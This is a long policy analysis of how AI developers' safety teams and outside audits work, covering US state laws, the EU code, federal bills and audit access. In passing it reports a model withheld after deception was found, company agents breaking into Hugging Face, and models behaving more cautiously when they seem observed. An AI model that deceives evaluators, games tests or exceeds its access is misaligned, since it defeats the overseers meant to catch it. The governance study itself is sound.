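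GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of why employees worried about safety might stay at an AI developer. Someone at OpenAI had to look for deception, find it and persuade the company that it mattered. If the people most worried about deception had resigned that summer, OpenAI might have released the model. Employees who stay can also object in meetings, keep records and report what they see.

The strength of that case depends on what the safety team can do. If it can stop a launch, each good person who leaves weakens a real check. But a team that can only write reports that make a launch look responsible may reassure the public without protecting anyone. Employees know much better than regulators which kind of team their company has, so it matters when experienced ones leave because they have given up on changing the company.

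Departures can also help independent auditors. They need staff who understand how a developer works, and most people who do have worked for one. But if the employees most willing to object all leave, as Bengio advises, the safety team will be a weaker check, even if its name and formal powers stay the same.

### Which parts of the conflict each reform reaches

The table compares each reform with the critics' three premises, which concern the standard, the measurement and the gain. The last two rows cover simpler reforms that a company could also adopt.

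| Reform | Usually answers to | Standard | Measurement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team that can delay a launch | Chief executive | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Internal audit unit | Board | Makes visible to directors | Makes visible to directors | Leaves alone, unless the board keeps its pay separate from launches |
| Three lines of defence | Management and board | Makes visible to directors | Makes visible to directors | Leaves alone |
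| Board safety committee | Full board | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Changes for directors who hold no shares |
| Protected whistleblowing | Whoever receives the report | Makes visible | Makes visible | Leaves alone |
| Trust that elects directors | Its own founding rules | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Changes for the trustees |
| Threshold written by an outside medical body | Chief executive | Changes | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
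| Fixed pay and no shares for evaluators | Chief executive | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Changes for the evaluators |

A safety team looks useless in the table, although such a team probably did more than any other body listed to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The critics' premises are about how a company judges its product, while a power to delay launches affects how the company acts on that judgment. If the allegations in the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases are right, this power may be worth more to users than the table suggests.

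None of the reforms changes who takes the measurements, because a measurement taken by someone outside the company would no longer be internal.

### Evidence of real power

The best evidence that a safety team has power is a launch it delayed against the wishes of the people who wanted to sell the product. OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is a good but partial example. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as publicity, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes a stunt less likely. Still, it followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, when OpenAI's chief executive had his own reasons to be cautious. An assessor would learn more from a delay that the chief executive had opposed.

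An assessor should also follow up on later releases. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The company should be able to show how both models did on the same deception tests, and that the pass mark did not change between them.

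A record with no delays is harder to interpret. Suppose that one model in ten reaches its launch review with a serious fault, and that a powerful team catches 80% of those faults and delays the launch each time. The chance that this team delays nothing in 12 launches, the number whose safety reports Robinson oversaw, is

$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.8)^{12} \approx 0.37$$

A powerless team would certainly have delayed nothing. An assessor who started with a 50% chance that the team had real power should now lower it to about 27%. That is a reason to doubt the team's power but far from proof that it has none, and the doubt should be smaller still if product teams fix faults early because they expect a veto.

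An assessor can therefore ask for records that don't depend on a dramatic cancellation:

- For each launch, what the safety team recommended, what the company did, and who overruled the team and why.
- How many days of testing the company planned and how many the testers got.
- How much computing power the company promised the team and how much it delivered.
- Whether the head of safety can speak to directors without the chief executive in the room.
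- What happened to the careers of people who objected.
- Whether an objection about ordinary users, such as those affected by a crisis trigger, has ever held up a release.

The assessor is most likely to find nothing for the last item. A team may have full power to stop a model that could help build a biological weapon but none to stop one that flatters a lonely teenager. The assessor should ask about the two separately, since respondents may take "safety" to cover only the first kind of risk.

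## Checking which audits laws and pledges already require

An assessor can see a company's launch records and testing schedules only if the company hands them over or a law compels it to. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to pass a law requiring large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, but the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors much sooner, and legislators in Washington and Sacramento have proposed stricter checks. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

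### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden.

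The Act concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

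From 1 January 2028, each company must publish and follow a safety framework for these risks. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the Act and to assess its internal controls. Because the Act requires the company to follow its framework, much of the audit involves checking the company's conduct against a document it wrote itself.

The company picks the auditor, who must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. The auditor's report explains each way the company fell short and recommends improvements. Within 30 days, the company publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue,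 so an embarrassing report may worry it more than the fine.

### Compliance and adequacy

Illinois requires a *compliance audit*, which examines whether a company followed its own policy or the law. An *adequacy audit* examines whether the company does enough to control the risk.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that gives usable instructions in more than 5% of attempts. A compliance auditor checks that the company ran the tests and released no model that exceeded 5%. An adequacy auditor also considers whether 5% is low enough, and whether the tests resemble what a capable attacker would try.

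A worse company can get a cleaner compliance audit by promising less. If one developer makes 20 specific promises and keeps 18, while another makes three vague promises and keeps them all, the second has the cleaner record. After a few years of published audits, the first developer may decide to promise less. Illinois limits this incentive by listing matters that every framework must cover and by requiring a published justification for any material change, although the developer still sets the thresholds.

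Adequacy audits are harder to do well than compliance audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that designers of AI tests still struggle to measure what they intend to, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the 5% threshold, but they would probably agree on whether the company ran the tests. A compliance audit would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, and the review of internal controls could show whether the safety team has the power the company says it has.

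### How California and New York lost their audit clauses

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, has the same $500 million revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as the Illinois law. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they followed the framework. The framework has to cover internal governance and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, according to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

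The law requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe a particular standard, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The explanation has to cover developers' use of outside assessors, though the law doesn't specify how much those assessors must do.

An earlier *SB 53* analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a clause that would have required auditors to check each year, starting in 2030, whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then dropped the clause to meet opponents' concerns, and cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

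Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported it. The removed clause provided for compliance audits, which would not have examined whether developers' safeguards were adequate.

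In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's general approach. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, but waiting leaves the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment. Until it does, checking depends heavily on officials, incident reports and whistleblowers. In September 2026 the state created a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

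As introduced, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify their compliance and to submit annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, and legislators at first refused to weaken the bill that much, according to City & State (2025). They won back a few stricter provisions, and Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it the next year. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to AI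 Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

The final law does not require audits, but Hochul may not be the one who removed the requirement. MultiState writes that an earlier amendment had "also" removed the bill's whistleblower protections, which suggests that legislators gave up the audit clause before her proposal.

Both states rejected advice from California's own expert group. Its report, the basis for SB 53, recommended outside audits and called independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare".

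### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

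Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for systemic risks. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Each company picks its evaluators and sends their reports to the European Commission's AI Office. It also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can disagree with them.

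The evaluators examine a model and have no duty to investigate how the company made its decisions. They might find that a model helps people plan cyberattacks, but they wouldn't learn that an executive had overruled the safety team.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, order the company to reduce a risk, and withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, far more than a first fine of $1 million in Illinois. The Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign the code.

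The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companies must also consider other large-scale risks, including risks to public health. A chatbot that worsened depression across Europe might count as a systemic risk, but mishandling a single user's crisis would not.

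### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on companies' pledges. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House with four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force set the dates on 3 December.

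Each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards itself. Starting early could help if the auditor comments on the drafts, but advising on a standard and then judging compliance with it would make the auditor less independent.

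The companies pick their own auditors and have no deadline for finishing the audits. The published commitments don't specify who will read the reports or what should happen after a bad one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", so a company that missed a deadline would break a promise to the president without breaking the law.

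The accord's advantage is that its auditors should be in place a year before Illinois requires any. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider a trial audit before the law demands one, so that they can find and fix problems early. An auditor hired under the accord could run that trial. A private trial also helps the company's lawyers, because the company can correct embarrassing faults before an auditor has to describe them in a published report. Users benefit too if the company does correct them.

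### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July 2026, would require both kinds of audit. Its sponsor is Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as Illinois and sorts developers into two groups by their figures for the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
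|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor would also assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out. The company would pick the auditor, publish a redacted report within 30 days, and send the redacted version to the Department of Commerce. Another clause tells the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts, so the bill needs to clarify which version officials would see.

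An *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess AI developers, would assess adequacy. The developer would choose its IVO and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so that the developer couldn't soften the findings before officials read them. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that was enough.

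The bill defines "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation by comparing benefits with risks. In simplified form, a model passes if

$$B > p \times L$$

where $B$ is the model's expected benefit, $p$ is the probability of a catastrophe and $L$ is the loss it would cause. Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $2 billion and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose that a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe, which would save $500 million in expected damage. On a literal reading, the IVO couldn't call the model's risk unacceptable because the company had declined to buy the safeguard. Under negligence law, a court could well find that refusal careless.

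Under the definition, society has a say in what is adequate, which it doesn't when a developer sets its own threshold. But the definition also allows a more profitable or useful model to pose more risk, even if the people who would be harmed are not the ones who benefit.

A bad report has weaker consequences than the timetable suggests. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire an IVO, deny it access, ignore its report or mislead the department, but none for inadequate safeguards alone. The department could write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and the effect of a bad report would depend largely on those rules.

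If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Violating either could cost $10 million a day.

The bill limits lawsuits against IVOs but gives developers no *liability shield*, which is legal protection from some lawsuits in return for passing an assessment or meeting a standard. After a catastrophe, injured people could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade more organisations to become IVOs, since one verdict could destroy a small firm. It also removes a reason for IVOs to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main one.

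The first adequacy report could be years away. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write licensing rules. If it then took six months to license the first IVO, very large developers would have another year to hire one, until about the end of February 2029. The first report might not be due until August 2029.

### Federal law against state law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. A single national rule would spare developers the growing patchwork of state requirements that Levi and colleagues describe. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind before Illinois passed its own. For people who favour audits, the danger is that the federal law might end a working state audit requirement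 long before federal audits begin. The word "new" may also lead to litigation, because Illinois could argue that its obligations predate the federal ban.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, earlier released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. They had not formally introduced it by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's ban covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

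Congress has not passed either text. Bills that have not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then have to introduce it again.

### What the companies propose

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

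In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to hold off competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can afford an audit more easily than a new rival can. High revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern by exempting small companies.

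A company that asks for outside evaluators deserves some credit for inviting scrutiny that could hurt it. But Amodei's proposals concern the dangers of very capable models, where the company and the public share many interests. They would expose Anthropic to less legal liability than an outside audit of how Claude treats people in distress.

### California's Assure Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (Assure) Act. It would strengthen SB 53 and put evaluators inside large AI companies. The state would assign these evaluators, whereas companies choose their own under the Illinois law, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act.

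The main complaint about SB 53 in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) is that it's unclear whether any incident in the past year, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, was serious enough for the law to require a report. This is unclear because the September 2025 version of SB 53 had a narrowed definition, under which a loss of control counted only if it caused death or bodily injury, and breaking into another company's computers needn't injure anyone. The public therefore learned about such incidents mostly because companies chose to disclose them.

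The new bill would require developers to report these incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would cover more companies than SB 53 and extend California's rules to model development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the bill would lower the computing threshold to $10^{25}$ operations and add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, to the list of catastrophic risks. Only developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development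 of the most advanced AI would have embedded evaluators.

An evaluator who works inside the company every day can notice a rushed test or a changed threshold as it happens, which an annual auditor might miss. But the evaluator would also get to know the staff and might come to share their view of which shortcuts are reasonable, just as risk officers in banks grow close to the people they monitor. Having the state assign evaluators helps, because their next job wouldn't depend on the company's approval unless they hoped to work there later.

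The bill's sponsors include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, says full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, which leaves little time to get the law right. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, strongly endorses the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing. He reports that Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, also supports it, but that doesn't commit the company.

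Mowshowitz expects opponents to call the bill regulatory capture, and replies that it would significantly restrict only the leading developers. A stronger objection is that Congress may override it. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring outside assessment of catastrophic risk, and Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act draft could also conflict with some of California's proposals.

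The Assure Act had just been introduced when these comments appeared, and legislators may change it a great deal. State Senator Josh Becker introduced a companion bill the same day. It would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide computing power between research, serving customers and reducing risk. Independent verifiers would check the figures. An assessor could use them to see whether a safety team gets the computing power it was promised.

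### How far these audits reach a single user

Most of the audits and tests described above concern large-scale disasters.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Harms covered | Outside check | Who picks the outsider | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Signed; audits from 2028 | Catastrophic | Annual compliance audit | Developer | Lawsuit by the attorney general |
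| California SB 53 | Law | Catastrophic | None required | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, amended in March | Catastrophic | None required | – | – |
| EU code | Voluntary, under a binding Act | Systemic | Tests of models, with exceptions | Developer | Orders and large fines from the Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary | "Model safety" | Auditor hired by 31 December | Developer | Left open |
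| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Catastrophic | Compliance audit; adequacy assessment for the largest | Developer, from licensed IVOs for adequacy | Publicity; suspension if risk is imminent |
| Assure Act | Introduced on 7 December | Catastrophic, including self-improving AI | Evaluators inside the company | State | Emergency order |

Neither the death of Adam Raine nor the killing of eight people at Tumbler Ridge would meet the threshold in Illinois, California or the FRONTIER Act. A thousand suicides over a year probably wouldn't either, because they would be separate incidents. A lawyer would also struggle to fit a chatbot's encouragement of suicide into the listed kinds of conduct.

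Legislators have a decent reason for this focus. The threat of lawsuits already gives companies some reason to prevent individual deaths, but it is too weak for disasters that would bankrupt them, as Ramakrishnan's example of the $5 billion developer showed. Outside inspection is therefore most needed for those disasters. But lawsuits come only after the harm, and companies that fear them don't always act in users' interests.

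Some of these audits might still help users indirectly. If an Illinois auditor found that executives routinely overruled the safety team on catastrophic risks, a user advocate would have good reason to doubt that the team had more influence over ChatGPT's crisis trigger. A favourable report would be less informative, since a team with power over catastrophic risks may not have it over ordinary ones.

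Whistleblower rules have a similar gap. SB 53 protects safety staff who report either a danger to the public from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. An employee who thought the crisis trigger was set too low to serve users would have to rely on California's general labour law. That law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a statute or regulation, and a badly chosen threshold may not violate either.

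The FRONTIER Act would leave states room to do more for users. Its ban on state auditing rules applies only to catastrophic risk, and it expressly lets states protect minors from harms such as content that promotes self-harm. A state could therefore require an independent audit of how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers or adults. It might have more trouble requiring companies to report adult suicides linked to a chatbot, because the bill's ban on state incident-reporting rules covers "safety or security incidents" without limiting them to catastrophes. Negligence suits like the Raines' should still be possible, since negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers.

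Regulators could obtain an audit without a new statute. The eight state attorneys general suing OpenAI could make an independent audit of its crisis safeguards a condition of any settlement, much as US regulators have done in privacy cases. A developer's board could also commission an audit at any time. The six companies in the White House accord are choosing their auditors this month, and any of them could ask its auditor to examine the treatment of distressed users.

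## Setting an audit's scope, criteria and access

An auditor's findings depend on what the company has agreed to let them examine. In summer 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. Michael Chen, an adviser to California's emergency services office, then called for a deeper outside investigation of the misalignment behind the incident.

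Legislators can also set an audit's scope too narrowly. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Which harms, and which parts of the company

Brundage and colleagues want audits of the leading developers to cover four categories of risk:

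- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- Information security, such as theft of a model or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of how people and AI systems interact. Examples are emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that a chatbot causes or feeds, and help with self-harm.

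An audit with this scope would cover the harm alleged in the Raine case. The researchers reviewed 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that their categories covered every incident that involved a leading general-purpose system and caused very significant harm. They chose to exclude slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. A user advocate might want to include some of those.

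An auditor can be right about one component and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways to make one. In an audit of ChatGPT's crisis trigger, the auditor might test the detector on the newest model while many subscribers use an older one with different settings. OpenAI might change the threshold after the test, or route messages differently for some users or at certain times of day. The detector and the cautious model might each work well alone but fail together because the cautious model takes over without receiving the earlier messages that triggered the detector. Or the public product might be secure, but too many employees could open the database of flagged conversations.

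They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Governance includes who is responsible for a decision, how staff make it in practice, and whether the culture tolerates cutting corners. It matters most for a crisis trigger, because user interests and liability are competing reasons for the decisions people make about it. Understanding governance also helps auditors interpret other evidence. For example, a memo about the trigger is easier to judge once they know who wrote it and what that person stood to gain.

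### What to judge the company against

In Brundage and colleagues' design, the auditor verifies the company's claims, then compares its practices with its policies, the relevant regulations and industry best practice. All three standards may be inadequate for judging the crisis trigger. OpenAI wrote its own policy, the new AI safety laws mostly concern catastrophes, and industry best practice may be no better than what several companies with the same conflict of interest happen to do.

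Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of validating the ones the company selected. An auditor could ask a panel of clinicians and users, including people who have been through a crisis, how many needless interventions they would accept to catch one more real crisis. The threshold formula requires that ratio. The panel should set it before anyone sees the results, since a company that already knows its error rates can argue for a ratio that makes them look acceptable. If the panel can't agree, the auditor can report the company's results under several ratios and let a regulator choose.

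The auditor can check some criteria without anyone knowing the right threshold, such as whether the company recorded a reason for each change, whether that reason concerned users, and whether clinicians saw the change again after the lawyers commented on it. A company could meet all of these criteria and still have a bad trigger, so they supplement the ratio but can't replace it.

### Four levels of assurance

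Two audits with the same scope can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise as the auditor sees more and relies less on unverified claims. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
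| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on and off; an organisation chart, some internal documents and key staff | Nearly everything the company states, including that staff follow the documents | Feasible; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the areas not sampled resemble those sampled, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment in confidentiality and standard methods |
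| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety as staff send them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, and sites that several independent teams inspect at short notice | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

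"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It suggests that AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

An AAL-1 auditor of the crisis trigger could stage conversations with ChatGPT and read OpenAI's description of how the trigger works, but would have to trust OpenAI that real users get the same settings and that staff made the decision as the documents describe. AAL-2 is probably the lowest level worth paying for, because it lets the auditor read decision records and question people from the safety, policy and product teams. Such an audit should catch sloppiness, cherry-picked tests and policies that staff ignore, but it could still miss deliberate concealment.

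Outside assessments already vary widely in depth, and METR's (2026) assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 looks like AAL-1 at best. Before the model's release, METR had 10 business days of API access to test the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

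In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to make that distinction. However, this work concerned AI that speeds up AI research, and auditors would need a separate agreement to get the same depth of access to Claude's handling of distressed users.

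### The records that would reveal the conflict

An auditor needs records of real conversations to examine a crisis trigger. Staged conversations may mislead, because models can behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research group Transluce found this in August 2026 by varying the user's apparent identity while keeping the task the same. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI labs tended to be more cautious. A model might likewise handle a crisis more carefully if it looks like a test.

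Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are sound, because an auditor needs real conversations to estimate how often the detector errs and staged ones to find failures that no user has run into yet.

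The auditor should draw the sample, since a company that draws it can leave out whatever it likes. It also helps to choose a week that has already ended, so that the company can't adjust the trigger for the audit. The company then has to keep its logs until the auditor has drawn the sample and collected the records.

The auditor also needs the full history of the thresholds: every value, the date it took effect, which users it applied to and who approved it. The auditor can compare these dates with those of lawsuits, launches and waves of complaints. If the company made its detector more sensitive the week after a lawsuit, with no new clinical evidence, it may well have been trying to limit its liability. But a lawsuit can also alert a company to a danger it had overlooked, so the auditor needs the reasons that staff recorded at the time.

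The history should be complete because small changes add up. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, makes this argument about training. Each correction may be reasonable, but together they can change the model's behavior in ways that nobody chose. A crisis trigger could drift in the same way through ten modest adjustments, each reasonable on its own.

Abandoned studies are the hardest thing for an auditor to find because they leave few records. The auditor can collect research proposals, requests for data or computing time, and the agendas of review meetings, then compare them with the studies that staff finished. Suppose staff made 40 proposals in a year, 10 of them about harm to users. If 6 of those 10 were dropped after legal review, compared with 2 of the other 30, the auditor should ask why. The reason might be innocent, since studies of harm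 often use sensitive data, which raises more legal questions.

Documents alone won't explain such a pattern. Chiodo says that an auditor given a million documents can't get anything done, just like an auditor given none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. The auditor could separately ask the clinician, engineer, lawyer and product manager why the crisis trigger's threshold is where it is. The company shouldn't choose whom the auditor interviews or have a manager in the room.

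If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The auditor might report that the company would not show how it had set the threshold, and that readers should not assume it had followed its clinicians' advice. The researchers also want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly, because a company could otherwise delay an audit until the findings no longer matter.

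### Legal privilege, trade secrets and users' privacy

Even an honest company may have good reason to withhold some of these records. US law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. If a company voluntarily shows that advice to an outsider, it may lose the protection, and people suing it could then demand the same documents. The company therefore has reason to keep its lawyers' comments on the crisis trigger from an auditor, although those comments may be the most direct evidence of the conflict.

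The auditor can work around much of this restriction, because the privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts. The company can disclose what the clinicians proposed, which threshold it applied to users and who approved it. It can also list the documents it withheld, with their dates, authors and recipients, as parties to a lawsuit do. If the threshold changed between two withheld emails from the legal department, and nobody can give a clinical reason, the auditor has reason to suspect that legal concerns influenced the change, even without reading the emails.

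Krywko reports that Amodei's plan for evaluators inside Anthropic would let the company redact privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since nobody should publish instructions for evading a detector of planned violence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, has a better objection, which is that companies will decide on redactions for political and commercial reasons. One remedy would be for someone outside the company to check each redaction against the rule.

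Trade secrets can limit how much evidence an assessor publishes, as happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they can't evaluate it themselves.

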